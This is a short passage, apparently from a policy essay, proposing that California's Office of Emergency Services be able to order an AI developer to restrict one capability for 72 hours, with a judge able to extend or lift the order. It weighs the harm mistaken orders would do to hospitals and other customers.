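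Even a skilled analyst at Cal OES who read an alarming report could only forward it. A limited emergency power would help. For example, the office could order a developer to restrict one capability for 72 hours, after which the restriction would lapse unless a judge extended it. Some of these orders would be mistakes, and they would harm hospitals and other customers as well as the developer. The 72-hour limit would contain the damage, and the developer could ask the judge to lift the order sooner.
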